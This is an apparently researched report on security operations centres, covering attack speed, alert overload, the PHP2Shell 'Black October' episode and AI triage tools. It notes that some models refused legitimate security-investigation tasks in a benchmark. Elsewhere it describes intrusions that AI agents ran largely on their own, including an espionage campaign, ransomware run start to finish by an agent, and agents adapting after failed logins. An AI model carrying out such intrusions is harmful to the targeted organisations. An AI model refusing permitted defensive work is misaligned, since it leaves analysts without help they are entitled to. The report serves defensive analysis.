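Detection alone takes more than four times as long as the 27-second deadline. A person could meet that deadline only under very favourable conditions, such as when the analyst is already looking at the screen, there is only one alert, and no permission is needed. The response would then take 15 to 18 seconds if software took 5 seconds to show the alert, the analyst took 4 to 7 to read 200 characters and about 0.7 to choose among four buttons, and isolating the laptop took another 5. That leaves enough time to read one or two more log lines. An analyst who acts on so little information is doing roughly what a rule could do, and would have to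 watch the screen all day, which people do badly.

### Intrusions that AI agents carried out

Most of the attackers behind these figures were probably people, so agents might shorten the deadlines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the first prominent case, an espionage campaign, in November 2025. According to *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, a Chinese state group had used Claude against roughly thirty targets. KnowTechie reports that the attackers stole data from four of them.

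Anthropic estimated that the AI had performed 80 to 90% of the campaign. People stepped in at "perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign", according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*. The percentage is a share of the work, so the AI's speed can't be calculated from it. Flyingpenguin complains that nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the account.

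The attackers had, in effect, put a human in the loop, and they faced the same delays as a defender who waits for approval, but the delays harmed them much less. An undetected intruder can usually leave a decision until the next morning, while a defender who does so gives the attacker the night to keep working. Attackers can therefore have people make the important decisions and still move fast between them.

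In October 2026 CrowdStrike described four more groups, which had run their attacks between May and August. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises the findings from an article in WIRED:

- A group working in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine health care. One agent, called the supervisor, directed each step, and another carried it out.
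- A Chinese-speaking group compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia. Its agent did the reconnaissance, a person chose a course of action, and the agent then attacked by itself.
- An Indonesian-speaking group, the least skilled of the four, got into several Indonesian government domains and one in Bangladesh.
- A Russian-speaking group, apparently after money, also compromised several targets with simple, publicly available tools.

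CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told WIRED that people did some of the initial probing before handing over to the AI, and that none of the groups used new vulnerabilities. The groups exploited ordinary security failings at high speed and volume. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, quotes CrowdStrike's conclusion that engineering complexity is not the main barrier to scaling up such campaigns, since the two groups with simple tools still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike could study all four groups because they had left their own servers open to the internet. More careful groups might behave differently, and would be harder to find.

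Measurements of how fast agents work are scarcer. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports an interview at CrowdStrike's conference in which Meyers said that an agent belonging to VAULT PANDA, a Chinese group, ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes while CrowdStrike watched. That is one command every 3.2 seconds. If each command took up one 200-character log line, an analyst would need 81 to 131 minutes to read all the lines once, without checking any of them.

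In July 2026, the security company Sysdig disclosed JADEPUFFER, which it considers the first fully documented ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. According to Fidelis Security, no operator issued commands between the first access and the extortion, and the agent went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds.

In a story from November 2026, security expert David Kennedy said that an AI-driven attack had got past a company's two-factor authentication, stolen its data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes. International Business Times UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026) notes that the incident remains unverified. If the story is accurate, the 36-minute response in the table would have started isolating laptops about 20 minutes after the files were encrypted.

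Kurtz went further at the conference, saying that breakout time was over as a metric because AI attacks leave defenders no time. That is an exaggeration on CrowdStrike's own evidence, because 58 minutes is long enough for a quick team to intervene. Attacks may well get faster, though. Meyers said the four groups had nearly always used older models. Anthropic likewise found in its *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) that, apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse it described involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

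### Hutchins's objection

In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, rejects security vendors' claims that AI has recently brought attacks up to machine speed and that only AI can stop such attacks.

Attacks were spreading faster than people could respond long before language models existed. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected 10% of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected with another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes it had reached almost every vulnerable system. At that rate, one infected machine becomes nine in 27 seconds and more than 16,000 in two minutes, when the first alert appears in the time budget. WannaCry spread to between 3 and 16 million computers. Hutchins adds that an empty server put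 on the internet today would probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated attack attempts every day.

Language models are also slow. Hutchins calls generative AI one of the slowest forms of automation, because a model takes seconds to do what compiled code does almost instantly. In the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello", WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems. A criminal who wants speed would do better with an ordinary program.

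Hutchins argues that most criminals have little reason to adopt AI. They take the easiest route, and they can already buy ready-made malware and other services from specialists. Press coverage obscures this because every attack that involves AI makes the news, while ordinary phishing does not. Hutchins's example is PromptLock, which the press called the first AI-powered ransomware but which turned out to be a university research project. According to flyingpenguin, Hutchins also points out that breakout times were falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that AI is too expensive. In a British government test of Anthropic's Mythos model, each successful compromise cost between $8,000 and $42,000, and a criminal group could hire people for less.

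The conclusion is that organisations should prevent attacks instead of racing them, and that none of the necessary measures needs AI. Flyingpenguin lists the ones Hutchins recommends:

- protecting the passwords and login tokens stored on each computer
- giving every computer a different administrator password
- dividing the network into segments, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others
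- changing credentials regularly
- quarantining infected machines automatically

Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that several experts think established security controls can largely contain the threat from AI agents.

The historical part of the argument is correct, so AI did not create the mismatch between the speed of attacks and human reactions. The timing of the fall in breakout times is less decisive. The average fell by 14% in 2022, a year that was almost over when ChatGPT was released. But the largest proportional fall was in 2025, when attackers were using AI much more, though this does not show that AI caused it. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions came from basic human and systemic failures.

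Flyingpenguin agrees with Hutchins's recommendations but objects to much of the reasoning. Hutchins accepts CrowdStrike's breakout times but rejects its estimate that attacks by AI-using groups rose by 89%, although both come from the same data. Hutchins's cost argument uses a model that only about forty approved organisations could use, although much cheaper models can find some of the same flaws. Hutchins's claim about what criminals are doing rests on private experience, and nobody can check that or CrowdStrike's. Hutchins's post also leaves out an amateur in Addis Ababa who used consumer AI tools to breach at least fourteen companies.

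Hutchins was right that most groups had not adopted agents, but the number that have is growing quickly. Meyers said in September 2026 that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 adversaries using agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before that. The company tracks more than 290 named groups, so if all 26 are among them, they make up about 9%.

### Adaptation at speed

The best reply to Hutchins is that worms are fast but inflexible. SQL Slammer exploited a single flaw, so it could not infect a machine without that flaw. An agent can try another approach when one fails, as JADEPUFFER's did after its failed login. If agents combine a worm's persistence with a person's flexibility, defenders face a new kind of threat, even if each step is slower than compiled code.

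But human attackers already adapt quickly. In the law firm intrusion, the firewall blocked the file-transfer program at 2:44, and ten seconds later the attacker had opened Google Drive. JADEPUFFER's agent took 31 seconds to repair a failed login. Opening a website is easier, so the two times aren't directly comparable, but the law firm intrusion shows that a skilled person can change plan within seconds.

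Agents probably increase the number of intrusions that can adapt at once. A person can give full attention to only one victim at a time, just as an analyst has to take urgent alerts one by one. An attacker with enough money for computing can run an agent against each of fifteen hospitals simultaneously, and the agents do not get tired. A single victim therefore faces more attempts. If each method has an independent 2% chance of working against a particular network, an attacker who tries fifty different methods has a 64% chance of getting in (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64).

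The same calculation shows why prevention helps. If better security cuts each method's chance of success to 0.2%, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is only about 10%. In practice, attempts are rarely independent, since one good measure, such as dividing up the network, can block many methods at once. Meyers's remark that the four groups used no new vulnerabilities also suggests that prevention can work. So does a finding by Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, that the agents in the campaigns they tracked used standard tools and left distinct traces that defenders can look for.

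Defenders also have little time to prevent attacks when prevention depends on installing updates. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that, for flaws with public, working attack code, 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of the year came within 48 hours of the code's release. SiliconANGLE gives the example of React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software. The software's developers disclosed the flaw and released a fix on 3 December 2025. Working attack code appeared the next day, and two Chinese groups were attacking within 24 hours. An organisation that installs updates once a month would have been exposed for weeks.

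Sometimes no patch exists when an attack begins. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws, on average, seven days before the patch came out. Measures that do not depend on knowing the flaw, such as separate network segments and different administrator passwords, are therefore more valuable, as Hutchins argues.

Unlike the other measures on Hutchins's list, automatic quarantine takes effect after an attack has begun. It can be an ordinary playbook with no AI, and it can meet a deadline of seconds because someone decided before the attack which computers it may cut off.

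## Data volume: why most alerts are false and many go unread

Automatic quarantine works well only if the alerts that trigger it are mostly right, and in most SOCs the great majority of alerts are false. This is partly due to bad software, but also because attacks make up such a small share of recorded activity that even a very accurate detector flags mainly harmless events. It can easily flag more of them than a team has time to open.

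### Reading a day's logs

People could not do the detector's job by reading the logs themselves. Marc Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. A 200-character log line is about as long as 33 words, so it takes roughly 8.3 seconds, a little more than the earlier estimate, which used faster reading speeds. If a modest network records a million events a day, one person would need

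1,000,000 × 8.3 seconds ≈ 2,300 hours

to read them all once. That is about 290 eight-hour shifts, or more than a working year, for one day's logs. Large companies record far more. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioners' reports of SIEM platforms that take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. At ten billion, reading every line would occupy about 2.9 million people for a full shift.

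### The base-rate problem

Stefan Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what happens when software selects which events to flag. Suppose 20 of the 1,000,000 events in a day are malicious, a base rate of 0.002%. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alerts and 20 true ones, so about 98% of its alerts would be false.

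| | Events | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | 19.8 |
| Harmless | 999,980 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **about 1,020** |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is real:

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) / P(alert) = 0.99 × 0.00002 / 0.00102 ≈ 0.019

So only about 2% of the alerts are real. Reviewing all 1,020 at 15 minutes each would take 255 hours, or the full shifts of 32 analysts. The analysts would spend about 250 of those hours on harmless activity.

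People commit the base-rate fallacy when they hear that a detector catches 99% of attacks and conclude that an alert is 99% likely to be an attack. A similar confusion can lead a vendor and a customer to disagree about the same product. The vendor correctly advertises a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that the product flags 0.1% of harmless events, while the customer correctly finds that 98% of the alerts are false.

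Reducing false alerts helps far more than catching more attacks. Catching all 20 malicious events would raise the share of real alerts only from 1.94% to 1.96%. Cutting false alerts tenfold, to 0.01% of harmless events, would raise it to about 17% and reduce the work to 30 hours. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless event in 50,000.

A detector that strict would normally miss more malicious events, but an intrusion usually produces several, so the detector can miss some and still catch the intrusion. Axelsson assumed ten malicious events per intrusion. If a detector had a 50% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, it would flag at least one event in 99.9% of intrusions. But detections are rarely independent, since an intruder whose method avoids a rule once will probably avoid it every time.

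In a real SOC, the share of alerts linked to true attacks can be much lower than in the example. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 115 million network alerts from one SOC over four years. Ndichu and colleagues report that about 0.01% of that SOC's daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Most of the others came from failed attacks or legitimate activity.

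### Why the queue keeps growing

A team of ten analysts who each handle four alerts an hour gets through 320 in a day of eight-hour shifts. If 1,020 arrive, the backlog grows by 700 a day:

backlog after t days = (arrivals per day − capacity per day) × t

After 30 days the backlog holds 21,000 alerts, and if the team takes them in order, a new alert will wait 66 days. The backlog keeps growing at the same rate because the team's capacity does not rise with the number of alerts waiting. A smaller shortfall also creates a backlog, but more slowly. A team that could handle 1,000 of the 1,020 daily alerts would be 7,300 alerts behind after a year, or about a week's work.

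When alerts arrive irregularly, having enough analysts to handle the average number is not enough, because they cannot save the spare hours from a quiet day for a busy one. The waiting-time formula in the previous section gives the same result, since the wait grows without limit as the share of time an analyst is busy approaches 100%.

In practice, backlogs stop growing because teams leave alerts unread. The ten analysts can read at most 320 of the 1,020 alerts, so they must leave at least 69% unread. If they chose their 320 at random, they would see about six of the 20 real alerts. They would see all 20 with a ranking just precise enough to put those alerts somewhere in the top 320. Severity scores may still be too crude for this when a rule gives every match the same score, as Elastic's impossible-travel rule does.

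### Alert counts in surveys

Companies that sell security products have published most of the figures on how many alerts teams receive. Prophet Security, which sells AI systems that investigate alerts, surveyed 282 security leaders in 2025. They reported an average of 960 alerts a day, rising above 3,000 at the largest companies, and said that 40% were never investigated. Vectra AI, which sells attack-detection software, surveyed 2,000 analysts in 2023, all at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. They reported 4,484 alerts a day and said they could not deal with 67% of them. In a second Vectra AI survey a year later, the figures were 3,832 and 62%.

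| Source | What it counts | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security, 2025 | Security leaders' estimates | 960 |
| Vectra AI, 2024 | Practitioners' estimates | 3,832 |
| Vectra AI, 2023 | Analysts' estimates, larger organisations | 4,484 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Network alert logs of one SOC | 24,000–134,000 |

Organisation size probably explains part of the gap between the two companies' figures, since Prophet Security's largest respondents come fairly close to Vectra AI's average. The people answering also differ, and a security leader may think of the cases that reach the team while an analyst may count everything on the screen. Software can merge fifty related alerts into one case, so a team could honestly report either number. Yang and colleagues counted what the network sensors produced, before anyone looked at it.

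The survey figures are also hard to reconcile. Prophet Security's respondents said a full investigation takes 70 minutes on average. If a team investigated 60% of 960 alerts a day that thoroughly, it would need 672 hours of work a day, or 84 analysts working eight hours each, which few companies have. Most of those "investigated" alerts presumably got only a quick look. The surveys are decent evidence that teams leave many alerts unread, but the exact percentages depend on what respondents meant by an alert and by investigating it.

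### What analysts mean by false positives and fatigue

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21. Many of the alerts that practitioners called false positives were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the detector correctly detects the activity it was built to find, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, an administrator who scans the network for outdated machines sets off the same rule as an intruder looking for a way in.

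A more accurate detector would still raise these alerts, because the detector has made no mistake. It lacks knowledge of the organisation, such as who the administrator is and whether anyone had scheduled the scan. Analysts often carry this knowledge in their heads, and a new colleague or tool starts without it. Alahmadi and colleagues therefore recommend that alarms be reliable and come with context and an explanation.

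Alert fatigue is harder to pin down. Ndichu and colleagues define it by three quantities, any of which can exceed what a team tolerates:

- the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly judge malicious
- the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision
- the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift

Only the fall in accuracy is fatigue in the ordinary sense. A well-rested team of ten would still leave 69% of the alerts in the example undecided, and the low-prevalence effect can lead even rested analysts to dismiss real attacks. Shorter shifts would help tired analysts but would not relieve a shortage of capacity.

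The evidence that analysts become less accurate during a shift is weak. Ndichu and colleagues rely mainly on analysts' accounts of their own decisions, collected by Alahmadi and colleagues, and on similar reports from practitioners. Few of the 87 core studies in their survey tested a remedy in a working SOC. *Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* (Tariq and colleagues, 2025) groups possible remedies by whether software replaces the analyst, assists the analyst or shares the decision.

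### When a team can reasonably ignore alerts

Because a team at full capacity has to ignore something, it needs a way to choose. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose escalating an alert when its probability of being an attack is at least

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold t is about 9%. The average alert in Axelsson's example has a 2% chance of being real, which is below that threshold, so it would be worth investigating only if a miss cost more than about 50 wasted investigations, or some 13 hours of work. Most organisations would gladly spend that much time to avoid missing an attack. At the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues found, the break-even point is about 10,000 investigations, or 2,500 hours. If analysts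 cost an assumed $60 an hour, that comes to $150,000, still far below the $4.88 million that IBM's 2024 report gives as the average cost of a data breach.

By this reasoning, a team should investigate nearly every alert, which it can't do. The formula counts only the analyst's time spent on a false alarm, but when the queue is full, investigating a false alarm also leaves another alert unread. A team with a full queue therefore does better to rank alerts than to apply a fixed threshold. A missed alert also usually costs less than a breach, because the same intrusion may set off other alerts later.

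Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their threshold in a simulation on public network records, without analysts, and found that it greatly reduced the weighted total of errors. They compared it with a rule that escalates only at 70% confidence, which is bound to do badly when a missed attack is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm. More than half of the test records were attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how the threshold would perform in a SOC where nearly all alerts are harmless.

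A team can reasonably ignore a class of alerts if it knows why they occur and an attacker cannot easily produce the same pattern. For example, a company might stop impossible-travel alerts for sign-ins through its own VPN, because it knows the VPN's addresses and outsiders cannot use it without further credentials. Ignoring every impossible-travel alert that involves any VPN would be much riskier, because an attacker with a stolen password can rent a VPN for a few dollars a month.

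Past experience with one kind of alert is weaker evidence than it feels. If a team checks 300 such alerts and finds no attack, the true rate of attacks could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. After n checks with no attack, the upper limit is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks. Few analysts have checked that many alerts of one kind, and any who did would probably have stopped looking carefully well before the end.

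Overloaded analysts often ignore alerts in cruder ways. Ndichu and colleagues report that they suppress whole groups of alerts with blanket rules, skim by severity, and trust the tool's own scores too much. A skilled attacker can exploit all of these habits by triggering only the kinds of alerts that a team has stopped reading, which probably include routine malware alerts.

In 2013, monitoring software at the US retailer Target flagged malware on the company's network. A monitoring team passed the alert to security staff at headquarters, who did not act, and the attackers went on to steal 40 million card numbers. Target said afterwards that its staff had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up.

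### The PHP flaws and "Black October"

In October 2026, security teams around the world all had to decide at once how seriously to take two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. Alspach (2026) reports their severity as 9.2 out of 10 in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*.

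PHP's developers had known about one of the bugs since a security audit in 2024. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), they knew of no way to use it to take over a server, and every fix threatened to break other software or slow it down. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The developers had in effect treated a real warning as low priority, for reasons that were sensible at the time.

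*AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) notes that many earlier AI-generated bug reports had turned out to be false alarms or minor bugs, so researchers had some reason to be sceptical of new ones. But OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to identify a critical flaw, and how another company, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. After Calif's report on 11 August, fixing the problem became the top priority for PHP's security team.

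For two months the developers and several companies prepared the fix in secret. The last days went badly:

- **16 October:** Chainguard, a company that distributes software, hears that a PHP problem is coming. That night it finds the same flaw with an AI model and a basic prompt.
- **17 October:** Attackers make the earliest attempts that Amazon later reports.
- **19 October:** Rumours reach social media. A video that Calif publishes by mistake gives away more details, and copies circulate after the company deletes it.
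- **20 October:** People share supposed attack code, but the PHP Foundation finds none that works.
- **21 October:** Chainguard releases the fix more than six hours early, so attackers can study it before most users have it. The official patches follow.

*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Chainguard's head, Dan Lorenc, describing the overnight discovery of a serious flaw in PHP. The company already knew the flaw existed, which made the search much easier. But rumours gave everyone else the same hint three days later, and secrecy offers little protection once a short prompt can find the flaw.

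Operators took hundreds of websites offline while they waited for the patches or installed them. The official fixes covered only PHP 8.2 and later, and Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get one. The Internet Archive also ran older versions. Its staff used Claude to write their own fixes and other AI models to simulate attacks, and had the site running again within a day. Most organisations were slower. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake (2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*) that AI had made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit, while defence had not sped up.

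Meanwhile, analysts had to work out which reports of attacks were real. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report.

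Dozens of experts told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, that most of the public attack code for a PHP bug worked only in laboratory conditions. The main obstacle was a standard protection that places a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker does not know which address to target. Marcus Hutchins pointed out that some companies used "exploitation" to mean targeted attacks by skilled groups, while others meant mass attempts with code that could not work. A count that combines the two has the same problem as an alert count that combines break-ins with failed attempts.

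In *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026), Samantha Lewis, head of threat intelligence at the security company Armadin, said her team had spent days sorting through hundreds of purported exploits, many of which did not work. An exploit generally takes longer to check than an ordinary alert because somebody has to read the code and run it against a test server. Sabin also reports that at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, investigations that one consultant could once handle now need five to 20 people.

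The supply of bad exploits had been growing before October. VulnCheck, a company that checks published exploits, had reviewed more than 17,800 by mid-August, compared with roughly 20,000 in all of 2025. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the share its staff accepted from GitHub, a site where people publish code, had fallen from about 51% to 45%. Staff most often rejected entries because they contained no attack code, and next most often because they were AI-generated fakes. Many commercial security products treat GitHub entries as signs of risk without checking them, so a single fake can trigger alerts for many people.

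However, at least one attack was real. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) attributes it to a suspected China-linked group that used AI to help build its exploit. On 21 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had seen no exploitation of the flaws. On 26 October, it confirmed that attackers were exploiting them and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. An analyst who had dismissed every report of a PHP attack would have missed this one, even though almost all the other reports were false.

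The feared mass break-ins had not happened by 27 October, and on 3 December Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. In *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge that defenders only just won, thanks to a two-month head start. But the first days were quiet because the flaws were hard to exploit. Patching cannot be the main reason, since on 22 October the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and only about one million with the fix.

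Nobody could know on 21 October how long that would last. VulnCheck had found a way around the memory protection by 23 October, and somebody had built a scanner that could identify vulnerable servers remotely. Taking an important site offline for a few hours was therefore a reasonable precaution, even if the attacks it guarded against mostly failed.

Patching also reduced the sorting. Once a team had fixed a server and checked that nobody had already broken in, it could ignore further PHP2Shell attempts against that server, whether or not the attack code worked. Security companies with many customers could not ignore such attempts, because they had to advise people whose servers were still exposed.

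Besides PHP, the name "Black October" covers disruption to software developers' platforms, leaks of school data and break-ins at public companies (Scribner, 2026, *Black October*). OpenAI expects AI to find many more serious flaws in the coming months, and each one could bring another wave of patches, attack attempts and fake exploits. Lewis said the number of people needed to defend against this was becoming "entirely untenable", and security firms are turning to AI to speed up their investigations.

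## What AI systems add, and the errors they make

An AI system can open every alert in a queue that analysts only have time to sample. This helps if the system rarely closes a real attack as harmless, because people seldom look at a closed alert again. Many tests of such systems come from companies that sell them, and these tests measure time saved more often than attacks missed.

### From alert to verdict

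Ndichu and colleagues divide AI work on alerts into four stages. Software filters out alerts that are very probably harmless, ranks the rest, and groups those that seem to belong to the same incident. Language models then help analysts interpret the alerts. Products combine these stages in different ways, but the accountant's login from Warsaw might go through them as follows.

A statistical filter comes first because it is cheap to run. It learns from alerts that analysts have already closed or escalated, and scores a new one by features such as the rule that matched, the account and the type of network address. One simple method updates the odds of an attack:

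new odds = old odds × P(feature | attack) / P(feature | harmless)

In the earlier base-rate example, 20 of 1,020 alerts were real, so the odds that an alert is real start at 1 to 50. Suppose that addresses owned by hosting companies appear in 30% of real attacks and 2% of false alerts. The Warsaw address then multiplies the odds by 15, which raises the probability of a real attack to about 23%, and the alert stays open. If the address belonged to a VPN service that appears in 1% of real attacks and 40% of false alerts, the odds would fall to 1 to 2,000 and the filter would probably close the alert.

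The system then retrieves related records, such as the account's earlier sign-ins, the accountant's usual device and the outcome of similar alerts. A language model has no information about this accountant except what the records contain, so a poor search can produce a wrong verdict even when the reasoning is sound. The model reads the records, calls tools to fill the gaps, as the university's agent did, and stops when it has enough information for a verdict.

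A useful verdict comes with its evidence. In the accountant's case, the evidence might be that a hosting company owns the address and that the account has never signed in from Poland, with a link to the record behind each statement. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft agent that gives a verdict and a short explanation for each suspicious email that employees report. The agent closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts see only the others.

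### Context, time, cost and local knowledge

A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or parts of words). In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), a 128,000-token window held about 1,000 lines of raw system logs. In one scenario, three minutes of activity produced 1.78 million lines, enough to fill nearly 1,800 windows.

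The researchers converted such logs into a list of which program acted on which file or connection, reducing the 1.78 million lines to 3,189, or eight windows of 400 lines. But the model processed each window separately, so a step in the first window and its consequence in the fifth never appeared together. A larger window reduces this problem, though one ten times the size would still hold only about 10,000 raw lines. Even 1,000 lines is far more than a person can keep in mind, and an analyst would need more than two hours to read them once.

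Investigation also takes time, because the model has to wait for each search to finish before choosing the next. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents three times on each of 31 questions from a public exercise by the log-search software company Splunk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 6 tool calls per attempt, while DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 48 and scored lower. If we assume five seconds for each call and the reasoning around it, an average attempt would take Opus about 30 seconds and DeepSeek about four minutes. Both are faster than the ten minutes of look-ups and reading in the earlier time budget, but too slow to stop a 27-second breakout.

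Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 31 cents per attempt, including paid look-ups but not servers or analysts' time. At that price, investigating 1,020 alerts a day would cost about $316, while examining a million events would cost $310,000, so cheap rules and filters have to come first. If an analyst costs $60 an hour, a five-minute check of the result costs $5, about 16 times as much as the investigation.

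*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations of SOC costs. Most of the simulated configurations lost money, and the model's price mattered less than its accuracy and autonomy. When the most accurate models worked fully autonomously, the upfront investment that adoption could support rose from about 10% of normal operating costs to 80–90%. However, the simulations assume that the finished work is as good as human work, so they leave out the cost of a breach that follows from a wrongly closed alert. A SOC that removes human checks to save money takes on that extra risk.

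Models also lack local knowledge. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, who reported that models had too little technical depth and too little knowledge of the organisation. The practitioners put more of the blame on their own SOCs, which were not ready for the models. A model without local knowledge will struggle to recognise benign triggers, such as an administrator's routine scan.

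Some models also refuse security tasks, which a team would want to discover before an incident. In the Splunk exercise, refusals affected 5 of Claude Fable 5's 93 attempts, presumably because describing an attack can resemble planning one.

### A filter for 1,020 alerts

Suppose that a SOC puts an AI filter in front of the queue from the base-rate example. The filter closes 95% of the false alerts and wrongly closes 5% of the true ones:

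| | Arrive each day | Filter closes | Analysts receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| True alerts | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| **Total** | **1,020** | **951** | **69** |

The share of real attacks in the queue rises from 2% to 28%. At 15 minutes each, the remaining alerts take about 17 hours to review instead of 255, so three analysts can handle them. But the AI system misses about one attack a day, or 365 a year.

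The filter passes 19 of the 20 real alerts to the analysts, and the team was already missing attacks without it. The ten analysts in the earlier example had time for 320 alerts, so they would see about six of the real ones if they chose at random.

The ten analysts also have time to spare, so they could use a more cautious filter. If a different setting closed 80% of the false alerts and only 1% of the true ones, about 220 alerts would remain. The team could still read them all, and it would miss one attack every five days instead of one a day. A team should therefore set the filter by how many alerts it can read, rather than just making the queue as short as possible. Ndichu and colleagues recommend reporting how much a filter shortens the queue at a fixed miss rate, which would let buyers make this comparison.

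In practice, the team would not know that the filter misses 5%. The closed pile contains one attack among 951 alerts. Rechecking a tenth of the pile would take about 24 hours of work a day and turn up a missed attack roughly every ten days, if the analysts recognised it. Telling a 5% miss rate from a 10% one this way would take months. Planting test attacks would measure the miss rate sooner, but only for the kinds of attack the team thought to plant.

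The example also treats each alert as a separate attack, so it may overstate the number of missed intrusions when one intrusion sets off several alerts.

### Analysts with and without AI

Microsoft has published several studies of its own products. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) found that adopting generative AI was associated with a 30% shorter average time to resolve incidents. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) found that adoption was also associated with fewer alerts per incident, fewer reopened incidents, and faster handling of data-leak alerts and of conflicts between device policies.

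Neither study randomised who got the tool, and the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured differences could explain the results. For example, organisations that buy a new tool early may also be hiring or improving their procedures. Fewer alerts per incident could mean that analysts stopped attacks sooner or that software grouped the alerts differently. Reopened incidents are a better sign of quality, though a wrong verdict stands if nobody discovers the mistake.

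*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) tested Security Copilot, Microsoft's language-model assistant, by random assignment, so its results don't reflect differences between people who choose to adopt the tool and those who don't. Participants with Security Copilot were about 35% more accurate and 30% faster than those without it. However, they were administrators who manage accounts and devices, and their work involves far less uncertainty about what an attacker has done than security analysts' work does.

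In Bono's later trial, which is closer to triage, 167 professional analysts judged 25 emails each. They were divided into three groups. One group had no AI help. Another saw the emails the agent had flagged as malicious at the top of the list, along with its verdicts and explanations. The third group saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had chosen it.

The agent had classified all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono planted errors by swapping its verdict and explanation on some of them. This table shows how often analysts judged the emails correctly:

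| Verdict attached to the email | Analysts without AI | Analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 82% | 88% |
| "Harmless", correct | 65% | 86% |
| "Malicious", planted error | 52% | 46% |
| "Harmless", planted error | 83% | 54% |

Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure is partly calculated, because analysts in the trial judged every email and Bono then worked out what would have happened if they had seen only those the agent flagged as malicious. About 83% of the gain came from removing the other emails from the queue. When Bono assumed an agent that was right less often and a queue with more malicious emails, the gain fell to about threefold.

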